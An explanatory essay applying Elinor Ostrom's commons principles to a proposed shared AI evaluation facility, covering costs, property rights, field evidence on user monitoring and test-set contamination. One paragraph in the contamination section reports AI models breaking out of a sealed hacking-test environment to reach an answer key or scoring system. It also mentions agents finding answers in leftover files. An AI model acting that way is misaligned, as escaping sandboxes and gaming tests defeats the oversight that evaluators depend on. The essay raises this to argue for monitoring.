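# Shared AI evaluation infrastructure under Elinor Ostrom's commons principles: access for researchers and civil society without control

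## Ostrom's principles and the parts of a shared evaluation facility

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do, how often they fail and what harm they could cause. The companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier models, run many of these tests themselves. University laboratories, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), journalists and government institutes also test the models from outside the companies. A shared evaluation facility would pool computing power, test questions, secure environments and model access for these outside groups, few of which could afford or obtain them alone.

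Pooling raises the question of who makes the rules. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how irrigators, fishers and villagers govern shared resources, in some cases for centuries. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) sets out eight "design principles" that the long-lived arrangements had in common. Whether those principles could work for a testing facility that researchers and civil society use, but that no single user, funder or AI company controls, depends first on what the facility consists of and what "control" means.

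### What a test takes

Money is the most obvious obstacle. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices from the spring of that year. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools), spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). A single run is not enough because agents perform inconsistently. On one customer-service benchmark, success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent had to get the same task right in all eight runs. Running the full set of tests eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Researchers can cut the cost of simple question-and-answer tests a hundredfold while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but the best methods for agent tests cut it only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

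*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. An NGO could spend less by waiting, because the price of running any given capability drops soon after it first appears, but it would then get its results after the model had gone into general use.

Some of this spending is wasted on repeated tests. The Hugging Face article describes a company paying for a set of tests, then an academic group, an audit organisation and a journalist each paying to run part of the same set again, because hardly any of them publish raw outputs in a form others could use. *Messier* (2026) is one attempt to reduce this waste. It is a collection of agent test results that cost about $10,000 to produce and was released for others to build on.

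More money alone would not give an NGO everything it needs to evaluate AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts computing power, access to models, test data and tools as evaluation infrastructure, along with the funding, agreements and institutions that keep them available. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and a researcher who probes too hard may lose that access or face legal threats. Hardware is sometimes the smallest obstacle. In one medical study that Adan and colleagues examined, the whole evaluation ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, but the hospitals in five African countries that supplied the ultrasound scans had no part in the design or the analysis.

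A facility that filled these gaps would need six parts:

- Computing power: the chips or cloud accounts that run the tests and, where the testers have a copy, the model.
- Test sets: tasks with their scoring rules, some of them secret so that developers cannot train models on the answers.
- Secure environments: sealed-off computers where an agent can act, or a tester can handle dangerous material, without reaching the outside world.
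- Tools: software that runs the tests, records the outputs and scores them.
- Model access: either black-box, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs, or white-box, where the tester also sees the internal computations or the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).
- Expert time: people who write tasks, check scores and know the language or the field in question.

### Which parts run out

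Economists long sorted goods into private and public. In 1977 Vincent and Elinor Ostrom replaced that pair with four types, by separating two properties that the older scheme ran together. One is how hard it is to keep people out. The other is whether one person's use leaves less for everybody else, which they called subtractability. Both are matters of degree. The parts of a facility fall into the four boxes roughly like this:

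| | Subtractable: use leaves less for others | Barely subtractable |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater. In the facility: test sets, once several groups handle them | Public goods, such as weather forecasts. In the facility: open-source tools, published results |
| Easy to keep people out | Private goods, such as food and cars. In the facility: computing power, expert time, places in a full secure environment | Toll goods, such as theatres and private clubs. In the facility: black-box model access within the provider's limits, a secure environment with room to spare |

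Computing power is the clearest case. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, which applies Ostrom's ideas to AI as a whole, ranks it as the most plainly rival of the resources that AI depends on, and also as easy to meter and to deny. Model access is just as easy to deny. It behaves like a theatre seat until the provider's usage limits bite, and white-box sessions that tie up a company's engineers are closer to expert time. (Weights, which anyone who holds the file can copy, fit the table badly and need separate treatment.)

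A test set can shift from one category of good to another. Access is easy to restrict while the set stays in one locked room. But each use exposes the questions a little further, either to the developer whose model answers them or to other testers, and it is hard to trace where they go next. Once models have learned from the questions, which researchers call contamination, the set measures less for everyone. Test sets are therefore the part of the facility most like a fishery, because use depletes them and access is hard to control.

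Strictly speaking, then, most of the facility is a collection of private and toll goods that their holders would have to decide to share, not a common-pool resource. Ostrom's work still applies because the members would have to divide up the computing hours and keep the pool supplied, two problems her irrigators also faced. But fishers on open water worry mainly about too many boats, and they seldom face the danger that comes with easy exclusion, which is that one party can control who uses the computing cluster.

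The best-known argument against shared resources comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who wrote in 1968 that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". Each herder on his imagined pasture gains the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage, so every herder adds animals until the grass is gone. Hardin's pasture was open access, with no members and no rules. A governed commons has a known group of users who limit what each may take. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) reviewed 22 years of evidence since Hardin's essay and concluded that private, state and communal property could all be viable. A computing cluster that anybody could use without limit would probably be overused like Hardin's pasture. One with a membership list, quotas and somebody watching the queue is closer to a governed commons, though Ostrom warned that restricting access is not enough,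 because a limited number of insiders can also ruin a resource.

### The eight principles

Ostrom did not set out to find principles. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*, she recalls spending weeks looking for the specific rules that successful systems had in common, and thinking herself "a dope" for finding none. The rules differed from place to place. Irrigators in Alicante, who had a dam and could store water, auctioned some of it. Those in Valencia, without storage, tied water to land and took turns. What the survivors had in common appeared only at a more general level:

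| Principle (1990) | What it means | Counterpart in a facility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clearly defined boundaries | The resource has known limits, and so does the group entitled to take from it | A register of approved user groups and an inventory of the pool |
| 2. Congruence with local conditions | Limits on taking suit the resource and match duties to supply labour, materials or money | Quotas that follow the scarcity of each part and each group's contribution |
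| 3. Collective-choice arrangements | Most people whom the everyday rules affect can take part in changing them | User groups vote on quotas and queue rules |
| 4. Monitoring | Those who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them | Auditors of usage logs and leaks report to the user groups |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on the seriousness and context of the breach | A notice for a first overrun, then a smaller quota, then suspension |
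| 6. Conflict-resolution mechanisms | Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | A small panel rules within days on a disputed booking |
| 7. Minimal recognition of rights to organise | Governments do not challenge the users' right to devise their own institutions | The law lets the facility write its own rules of use |
| 8. Nested enterprises (for larger systems) | Several layers of organisation share all the tasks of governance | Each campus or NGO runs daily use; a consortium handles what they share |

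Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" in 1990 and declined to call any item necessary for success. Later researchers have tested it in the field, and their results need to be assessed separately.

Ostrom's principles support one another. Her explanation of why people follow rules draws on the political scientist Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers, which holds that most people comply as long as they believe others are complying too. Monitoring gives them that belief, and penalties reinforce it. The size of the penalties in her cases puzzled Ostrom. She had spent fifteen years studying police forces, in a literature which held that a penalty must outweigh the gain from the offence, but in the long-lived commons the first penalty was often far too small to do that. She came to see it as a way of informing people. The offender learns that others noticed, everyone else learns that the checks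 work, and a person who broke the rule by mistake or in a bad year keeps the group's trust.

Ostrom's list includes graduated sanctions but not graduated monitoring. Her monitoring principle concerns whom the monitors answer to. Monitoring some users more closely than others, according to risk, is an addition to her list, and a facility has good reason to make it. A group that sends ordinary questions to a public model through the facility's account can at worst overrun its quota, and a monthly log is enough to catch that. If a group working with a secret test set leaks the questions, the set loses its value that day and no later penalty restores it. For that group the facility would want named staff, recorded sessions and a check on every file that leaves.

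Ostrom's wording allows a heavy first penalty for a grave breach, but a penalty comes after the breach, while close monitoring may catch the file as it is being taken out. Close monitoring also means that somebody watches the most sensitive work and learns which company's model a group is testing and what it has found. Her requirement that monitors answer to the users therefore matters most for this work.

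Ostrom's 1990 text applies the nesting principle to appropriation (taking from the resource), provision (supplying and maintaining it), monitoring, enforcement, conflict resolution and governance activities generally, so layers of enforcement, with a local body below and a regulator above, would be only part of it. In one of her cases, nine *zanjeras*, irrigation societies in the northern Philippines, each ran their own finances and internal affairs. A federation board of their nine heads decided when to rebuild the dam they all depended on, and each society sent materials and work teams. For evaluation, a university could manage its own testers' bookings while a consortium bought computing time and negotiated with developers for everyone.

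The *zanjeras* also show how members without money can meet the second principle, that benefits must match contributions. Tenant farmers used these societies to gain long-term rights to land and water without any savings, by contributing work instead. Each membership share carried one vote, a portion of the land and a duty to supply labour and materials. In 1980 the average working member of the federation owed about 39 days of work. An NGO with no money could similarly contribute test questions, translations or hours spent checking scores.

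The seventh principle transfers less well. Ostrom had governments in mind as the outside power that could overrule the users. For an evaluation facility, that power may be a company, since a developer that can withdraw its model can override any vote the users take. The principle mentions only recognition by the state, which would not stop a developer from doing this.

### What "use without control" means

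Property sounds like a single thing that a person either has or lacks. Schlager and Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, took it apart into five rights, which different people can hold. Access and withdrawal are rights to do something under the existing rules. Management, exclusion and alienation are rights to decide what those rules will be, or to hand that power to someone else. The last column below gives one way to divide the bundle in a facility:

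| Right | In Schlager and Ostrom | In a facility | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | To enter the property | To log in and enter the secure environment | Each user group |
| Withdrawal | To take its products, such as fish or water | To spend computing hours, run test sets and keep the results | Each user group, within its quota |
| Management | To regulate use and make improvements | To set quotas, retire spoiled test sets and change the queue | User groups jointly |
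| Exclusion | To decide who may enter | To admit and expel groups | A joint body, under published criteria |
| Alienation | To sell or lease management or exclusion | To sell the facility or the votes in it | Nobody |

Schlager and Ostrom named the positions people hold as they gain more rights over a resource. In their account, Alaskan salmon fishers were authorised users. They had permits, and could even sell them, but the legislature and a state commission made the rules. The net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, were claimants. They agreed among themselves that no crew could set its net directly in front of or behind another's, but they could not keep newcomers away. Cod fishers in Newfoundland were proprietors. Their local committees ran a lottery for fishing berths, which only local fishermen could enter. Owners can also sell their right to manage the resource and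 exclude others.

The narrowest reading of "use without control" makes every researcher and NGO an authorised user, like the Alaskans. They can run their tests, but others make all the other decisions. Plenty of institutions work this way; Garrido-Merchán describes public computing programmes as strong on monitoring and weak on collective choice. But this arrangement contradicts Ostrom's third principle, that most people affected by the rules can help change them. Such a facility might be well run, but it would be a public service or a company programme, and her findings about self-governing commons would give little reason to expect it to last.

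There is also evidence that evaluators who can only use a facility remain dependent. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and separated authority over the design of a test from authority over the infrastructure it runs on. Groups with authority only over design never got beyond partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because their measure of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test. Twelve cases is also a small sample. The international joint exercises they examined are more informative. In 2025 Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. According to the published records, a lead institute ran those tasks. It also supplied the framework and the scoring instruments. Kenya contributed labour much as a *zanjera* member would, but without the share that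 members received in return. The records do not show whether Kenya chose that role, and Canada, a rich country, had a similar one.

The arrangement in the table falls between the authorised user and the owner. Each group tests in its own name. The groups make the everyday rules together, and no group, funder or developer acting alone can change those rules, shut out another member or sell the pool. "Use without control" here means use without unilateral control, which is compatible with the third principle.

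Whether this compatibility holds in practice depends on the voting rules. In Alicante, farmers with large holdings got no extra votes in the irrigators' assembly, which stopped them from dictating to the rest. But a farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote in that assembly and 1.2 to vote for the executive commission, and 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare. A facility that gave one vote to every group above some level of contribution could likewise prevent any university from dominating but exclude small NGOs from decisions.

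Admission is harder still. In a study of inshore fisheries that Ostrom reports in the Ingram and Hong volume, Schlager found that claimants could organise themselves, that a right to exclude outsiders strengthened them further, and that the right to sell mattered much less than economists had supposed. This favours giving users a say over who joins. But fishers are free to shut out strangers simply to keep more fish, while a facility with a public purpose could not let established laboratories turn away a newcomer because it competes with them for computing hours. That is why the table includes published criteria and a joint body, which give users somewhat less say over admission than Ostrom's proprietors had.

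Joint control of the pool should also not extend to the tests themselves. Adan and colleagues describe an independent evaluator as one that can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction and continue when new models come out. A majority of users could threaten these freedoms as easily as a company could. None of the five rights covers publication, because fishers don't need permission to describe their catch. Valérian Guillier and Mélanie Dulong de Rosnay have proposed a longer list for digital commons, in an abstract in *Power, Participation, and Heterogeneity in Knowledge Commons* (2025), a conference programme of the International Association for the Study of the Commons (IASC). Drawing on projects such as the Debian operating system, they suggest adding rights to represent the collective, manage conflict and change the licence. A testing facility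 would need a right to publish, held by each group individually.

### From pastures to knowledge

Ostrom extended her theory beyond natural resources. In *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003), she and the librarian Charlotte Hess argued that information could be analysed as a common-pool resource, and in 2007 they edited a book on knowledge as a commons. Levine, who wrote a chapter for that book, summarises their distinction between ideas, artifacts and facilities. Ideas are pure public goods, because learning one takes nothing from the person who had it. Artifacts are things that carry ideas, such as articles, maps and databases. Facilities are the libraries, laboratories and computers that house artifacts. In evaluation, a method for detecting deception in a model would be an idea, which use cannot wear out. The file of test questions would be an artifact and the cluster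 a facility, and both can degrade with use.

Madison (2024), in *Knowledge Commons Past, Present, and Future*, calls it flawed to apply Ostrom's conclusions directly to knowledge. People have to produce knowledge, whereas a fishery already exists, and knowledge does not run out, so the usual problem is getting people to make and share it. Madison and his colleagues therefore built a separate research framework that doesn't assume what the problem is in each case. Garrido-Merchán replies in effect that every layer of AI is subtractable in some respect, because even a dataset that anyone can copy needs curators, hosting and upkeep. That is a very broad use of the word, since almost anything needs upkeep. It seems better to accept Madison's objection for the tools and published results, where the difficulty is finding someone to maintain them, and to keep Ostrom's original problem of overuse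 for computing hours, expert time and secret test sets.

The most practical translation of Ostrom's principles so far concerns data. *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021), written by a group with members from Mozilla and the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University, turns the eight principles into questions for people who pool data and govern it together. One table of questions helps them plan or review their arrangements as a whole. A second covers each layer of the commons separately, because money, contributors' time and behaviour on the community forum need rules as well as the data. An evaluation facility also needs to be examined layer by layer, because a sensible quota for computing hours does not settle how often a group may run a secret test set.

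The data version changes some of Ostrom's principles. Boundaries now start from a shared purpose and set of values, sanctions take account of intent and harm, and nesting partly concerns whether one data commons can work with another. The seventh principle changes most. Ostrom's version protects users from governments that would override their institutions, while the data version prompts members to check how far their own decisions comply with data protection law, which nearly reverses the principle. The Mozilla Foundation presents the framework as a work in progress. It gives the founders of a facility a good list of things to settle, but leaves open whether a commons that settles them will last.

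## Irrigation, forests and fisheries: does monitoring by users work?

In the long-lived commons Ostrom studied, users monitored each other or paid guards who answered to them. Economists had long expected shared monitoring to fail, because watching a neighbour takes time, accusing him makes an enemy, and everyone else enjoys the benefit, so each user should leave the job to somebody else. Some of the old books of fines from her Spanish cases survive and show how the monitoring worked.

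### Who watched whom in the huertas

The river Turia feeds eight canals that water Valencia's 16,000-hectare *huerta*, the irrigated farmland around the city. More than 80% of the farms are smaller than one hectare. Eighty-four irrigators from two of the canals met in 1435 to write down their rules, some already centuries old, on who had a right to water, how to share it in bad years and what fines rule-breakers would pay.

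When water is low, which is most of the time, farmers take turns in a fixed order, generally from the head of the channel to its tail. When his turn comes, a farmer opens his gate and takes what his crops need, as long as he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round. No farmer knows exactly when his turn will come, so he works near the canal as it approaches. From there he can see if the neighbour ahead of him runs over his turn, and that neighbour can see if he tries to start early.

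Guards called ditch-riders also patrol the canals. The farmers pay and monitor them. The syndic, an elected chief, ranks above the ditch-riders. He must own and farm land on the canal, and he can lose his post if he distributes the water unfairly.

A farmer with a complaint against a neighbour, a guard or the syndic can take it to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that meets every Thursday outside Valencia's cathedral. The syndics of seven canals sit on it, and the one whose canal is in dispute takes no part in the decision. The court questions the parties in front of a crowd, with no lawyers, and decides the case immediately under that canal's rules.

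The surviving records of fines come from Castellón, a *huerta* with a similar organisation. Cases there led to 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42% of the fines were for taking water illegally, and the others were for harm such as flooding a road or wasting water. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appeared only once in the book of fines.

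Ostrom used these figures to estimate how often people cheated. Castellón had about 1,000 households, and a two-week rotation gave each of them roughly 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 chances in all. The books record about 200 thefts, or 0.8% of those chances. Even if the true number was four times as high, farmers passed up about 97% of their chances to steal. But the estimate depends on guards catching a fair share of the thieves, which nobody can check from a list of those they caught.

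Officials could impose heavy fines but usually charged a few pennies, and they adjusted the amount to the offence, the state of the economy and probably what the offender could afford. Fines were low even though the syndic kept two-thirds of each one and the accuser kept the rest, which gave both a reason to ask for more.

Ostrom took the Spanish material from other scholars' research, and historians have since revisited it. Garrido (2011), in *Las instituciones de riego en la España del este*, re-examines these irrigation communities in light of her theory. Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, calls for updating her account and the earlier work behind it. The *huertas* are therefore better used to illustrate how user monitoring can work than to prove that it does.

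### Why watching was cheap and first fines were small

When irrigators took turns, monitoring required almost no extra effort. Those with the strongest reasons to cheat stood next to those with the strongest reasons to stop them, and all of them were already there for their own water. Ostrom found the same pattern in a Turkish fishery where boats rotated between sites, and in how Swiss and Japanese villagers organised work teams on their mountain commons.

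Monitoring also benefited the people who did it. A guard might keep part of the fine, and a farmer who caught a thief gained standing. Ostrom adds that even a farmer who caught nobody learned from watching the canal whether his neighbours were keeping the rules, a benefit that earlier theory had missed.

Small first fines made allowance for people who broke a rule out of need, such as a farmer who would have lost heavily by waiting for his next legal turn. Sometimes the rule itself was wrong. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard once found thirty people cutting poles on the common land before the official opening day, including the heads of leading households. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. The village still fined them, but it accepted a donation to the school instead of the usual sake.

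The Economic History Society's *Water Theft As Social Insurance* uses trials of farmers in the self-governed irrigation community of Mula, in south-eastern Spain, to argue that allowing some offences can leave the community better off.

How much rule-breaking a community could tolerate depended on the damage it did. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka was sneaking onto the commons at night, and some cut trees larger than the rules allowed. Inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised and believed the problem would pass without really hurting the commons. In Shiwa, a village with the same tradition of self-government, a severe drought made water so valuable that even the guards were tempted to break the dikes. One breach could ruin other people's harvests, so all the adult men patrolled together every night until the emergency ended.

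### Evidence from many cases

A handful of old institutions cannot show whether these arrangements usually work. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) collected 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's principles and coded 77 separate cases from the detailed ones. For each case, they recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. The table gives their results for the principles most relevant here. Phi measures how closely two yes-or-no facts are associated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

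| Condition | Successes among cases that had it | Successes among cases that lacked it | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors of any kind | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 0.59 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 0.79 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 0.47 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 0.40 |
| Nested layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 0.26 |

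The gap between the first two rows is the most useful result for designing a shared facility. Ten communities failed despite having monitors, but only one failed with monitors who were accountable to the users. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal that suggest why. In one, households hired and paid two guards and checked their work. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, villagers did not supervise them, and by the end of the study people were taking too much from the forest.

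The evidence for graduated sanctions is weaker. Seven communities failed despite having them. Adopting sanctions formally may make little difference unless they are enforced. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all had a formal scale of penalties, but only the successful one applied it strictly. A few critics doubt that penalties are needed where social ties are strong. One study of water management in Zimbabwe found that villagers preferred to spend their time negotiating agreement.

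These numbers are fairly fragile correlations. Many studies lacked information on some of the principles, so each row covers a different group of cases, and only ten cases lacked accountable monitors. The coders also relied on the original researchers' judgements, and a researcher who admires a well-kept forest may be more likely to describe its guards as accountable.

Poor forest condition can also lead villagers to start monitoring. In a statistical study of 95 community forests in India, villages with guards had forests in worse condition. The researchers concluded that villagers hired guards because their forests were already in poor condition.

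### The six-country trials

Random assignment deals with that problem. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) ran coordinated trials in six countries, reported in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. They introduced monitoring to 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others.

| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring / without |
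|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 / 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by individuals and industry | 80 / 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 / 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 / 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 / 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 / 50 |

According to Purohit's policy brief of the same title, NGOs or other partners began with workshops in every country except China. In all six countries, community members trained as monitors, received incentives for their work, checked the resource and reported the results to their neighbours. The trials ran for 12 to 15 months. Researchers then surveyed residents and measured the resource through forest loss, water pollution or the electricity that wells consumed.

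Across the six sites, monitoring reduced use of the resource and made users more satisfied and better informed. Slough and colleagues call all these effects modest. The largest reductions came where overuse was most acute. People's willingness to look after the resource did not change consistently, rising in Liberia and falling in Peru.

Judging by the trials, a new institution can start monitoring without an established tradition. In five of the six countries, at least 80% of the communities kept monitoring in every quarter of the year, even though the idea had come from outside. This matters for an AI evaluation facility because a funder or a group of universities would have to set it up within a few years, whereas the irrigators Ostrom studied developed their rules over centuries.

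But the trials tested only part of what happened in Valencia. The monitors mostly reported on the condition of the forest or the water, and the common programme had no scale of penalties. Cox and colleagues had proposed splitting Ostrom's monitoring principle into two for a similar reason, with one part for watching users and one for watching the resource. A facility would need to do both, by logging how many computing hours each user takes and regularly checking whether a test set still measures anything.

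Brazil was the exception on uptake. Few communities there took up monitoring, and the rate fell during the year. The partner organisations had a weaker local presence, and the instruments did not work everywhere. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* adds that communities were less likely to monitor where leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. Costa Rica's communities also monitored groundwater and kept it up, so the difficulty of observing groundwater does not by itself explain Brazil's low uptake. Users can monitor a resource that is hard to observe, but they seem to need good equipment and steady help.

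3ie's *Designing effective land management programmes for both people and the environment* (2025) reviewed 60 programmes in low- and middle-income countries, including many that handed land management and monitoring to local groups. The programmes increased investment in forests and raised incomes. 3ie found no statistically significant effect on most other long-term outcomes, but most of its analyses pooled fewer than ten programmes and could easily have missed one. In one Kenyan programme that relied on community associations, land degradation persisted and in some areas worsened after the programme ended. If an evaluation facility's monitoring depends on a three-year grant, the problems it is meant to address could also persist or worsen after the grant ends.

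### Experiments on penalties

Laboratory games allow researchers to vary the penalties. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from regulatory failure*, had 288 students share a simulated resource for real money. At first, some groups could neither talk nor penalise one another, some could do both, and some could only penalise, which the researchers intended as an experience of abusive enforcement. Half the groups also received guidance based on restorative justice, with prompts to discuss whether and why to use penalties.

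Groups that started with little or no enforcement soon reached moderate cooperation through voluntary agreements, but stopped there without discovering how penalties could have improved their results. Guidance made a large difference to what groups learned after seeing penalties misused. Groups that received it learned restraint, coordinated their penalties and conserved more of the resource, while the others tended to abandon penalties or use them crudely.

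Restorative justice, as DeCaro and colleagues define it, includes hearings for both sides and a warning before any penalty, so it is close to Ostrom's graduated sanctions. But the experiment tested guidance about the whole approach and did not compare rising fines with flat ones. The case for graduated sanctions therefore still rests mainly on field evidence, which is weaker than the evidence for accountable monitors. The experiment does add a reason not to give new members a finished penalty code. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, groups accepted fines more readily and obeyed them better when they had voted for the system or created it themselves.

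Compulsory transparency may not be the best form of monitoring either. *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior* (Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues, 2020) compared mandatory information sharing with two voluntary versions in another laboratory game. It found that a voluntary version could lead to lower average extraction, though this is one result from one game. A facility that handles secret test questions could hardly make its logs optional, but it might let groups decide how much they tell one another about ordinary computing use.

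### How far the findings travel

Ostrom wrote that her main cases "were specifically selected because they have endured while others have failed". *On The Challenges of Governing the Online Commons*, from the Community Data Science Collective, quotes this passage against attempts to apply her principles directly to the internet. Selecting cases this way was a serious weakness in 1990, since villages whose commons failed might have had the same rules. It is less serious now because the review by Cox and colleagues includes failures, and Slough and colleagues chose at random which communities got monitoring.

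The Collective's other objection is stronger. Ostrom's farmers worked the same plots year after year and expected their grandchildren to do the same. They also differed little in wealth, skills or ethnicity. People online are scattered and often anonymous, and they can leave. An evaluation facility would fall between the two. It might have a few dozen member groups that know one another and apply for computing time every year, but students and staff would leave, and a large university would have far more money than a small NGO.

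That difference in money matters because people look after what they depend on. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 48 irrigation communities in south India in which cooperation was generally lower where ties to towns and markets were closer. An NGO without hardware would depend on the shared cluster, so it would have more reason to spend time checking the logs than a laboratory that could use its own cluster after a dispute.

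The effect of monitoring may also depend on Ostrom's other principles. She argued that monitoring works because users have written rules that are easy to enforce, know who belongs and can keep penalties proportionate. Cox and colleagues lacked the data to test such combinations, and the six-country trials added monitoring to whatever institutions already existed. The trials' modest effects may be due to the absence of these other conditions, but it is equally possible that monitoring has a modest effect anywhere. Links to larger bodies may be another such condition. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009), in *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*, found community management of a fishery less robust without them.

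Theorists disagree about whether findings from small commons apply at larger scales. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that research on small settings is relevant to international cooperation because the problems are often similar in substance and follow the same logic. It adds that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines what makes local cooperation possible.

Stern (2011), in *Design Principles for Global Commons*, is more cautious and extends the question to the risks of emerging technologies, which he treats as another kind of commons. He lists ways these larger commons differ from a village forest, and concludes that Ostrom's principles have "considerable external validity" but need to be modified and elaborated. Cox and colleagues did not test large systems, but they thought four features were most likely to carry over: costs in proportion to benefits,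 ways to resolve conflicts, nested layers and effective participation in making rules.

Mutual watching and light penalties are understandably absent from that short list, because both relied on physical details of village life. Watching required people to be at the canal, whereas a committee can vote by video.

### Four conditions to look for

The cases above suggest four conditions under which monitoring by users and small penalties work well, though Ostrom did not present them as a list. The first two mainly explain why people watched one another and cared about being seen. The other two explain why a community could start with a fine of a few pennies.

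The size of a breach doesn't determine whether its damage can be repaired. A group that overruns its booking by a week uses a lot of computing time, but the others can have the next week. Even one leaked test question, however, can't be made secret again. Shiwa's villagers faced breaches that were neither small nor easily repaired, so they tried to prevent every one.

| Condition | In the field evidence | What to ask of a testing arrangement |
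|---|---|---|
| Visible use | Farmers in Valencia could see the next gate; Brazilian communities struggled to track groundwater | Can users see cheaply what others are taking, or does only the host know? |
| Repeated dealings | Families shared a canal for generations and needed their neighbours' trust | Will the same groups still need the resource and one another next year? |
| Small first breaches | One early turn in Castellón cost a neighbour some water | How much harm can a group do the first time it breaks a rule? |
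| Recoverable damage | Yamanaka's inspectors believed the commons would recover; a broken dike in Shiwa could cost a harvest | Can anyone restore what the breach took, and how soon? |

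## Shared test sets and leaderboards: a resource that use can spoil

A secret test set meets few of those conditions, partly because nobody outside an AI company can see what goes into its training data. Researchers and companies have still shared tests for years. Disputes over two of them, Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath, show what goes wrong.

### How a test set loses its value

Contamination occurs whenever a model gets information about the answers other than through the ability being tested. Training on leaked questions is only one form of it. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes by which this information can reach a model, according to the precautions each one bypasses.

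The most familiar way for a test set to spoil is for its questions to enter a model's training data. This can happen when somebody posts the questions online, or when a tester sends them to a company's model and the company keeps the log and trains on it. Developers can search their training data for matching strings of words and delete them, but this misses paraphrases. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model trained on rephrased questions scored about as well as GPT-4.

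Secrecy keeps test questions from leaking, but it does not prevent the other ways a test can be spoiled, none of which require a leak. A private genetics test written from published case reports is compromised from the start if models were trained on the reports. A question about predicting a discovery becomes a memory test once the discovery is in the training data. Models may solve newly written word problems because they are familiar with an old template.

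Answers can also leak during the test. An agent with web access can look up the answer, and one without it may find the answer in files left in its working environment, such as the version history of the program it is supposed to repair. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, measured how much finding answers affects scores. They gave three small open models the same 135 questions with only the permitted material, then with an added document containing the right answer, and then with a matching document containing a wrong one. Scores were 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the right answer than with the wrong one, though some of that gap may come from the wrong answer misleading the models. One model's 5-point lead over a smaller model from the same family disappeared when both could find the answers. Luo and Peng planted the documents themselves, so their results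 don't show how often agents find answers in ordinary tests.

Testers usually respond by cutting the agent off from the internet, but this can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their sealed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI's first disclosure said the models had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the attack targeted the scoring system. Either way, the people who write a test cannot guarantee that a particular run was free of cheating. Somebody has to check the record of each run, so a shared facility would need to monitor the models under test as well as the groups testing them.

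Developers can also spoil a test without seeing any of its questions. A company that submits ten versions of a model and sees their scores learns a little about what raises the score, and it can release the version that happens to suit the test.

A test can also stop being useful because models have mastered it. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A saturated test no longer separates the best models, so it has to be replaced, as a contaminated one does. But its high scores reflect real ability, and no rule about who may use the questions would have kept it useful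 for longer.

### Chatbot Arena: many entries, one published score

Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, has no fixed list of questions to leak because its users write them. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the votes into ratings. It gives each AI model a strength, π, and sets the chance that model A beats model B at π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). In return for the public's prompts and votes, AI developers receive a ranking and data about what people ask and which answers they like.

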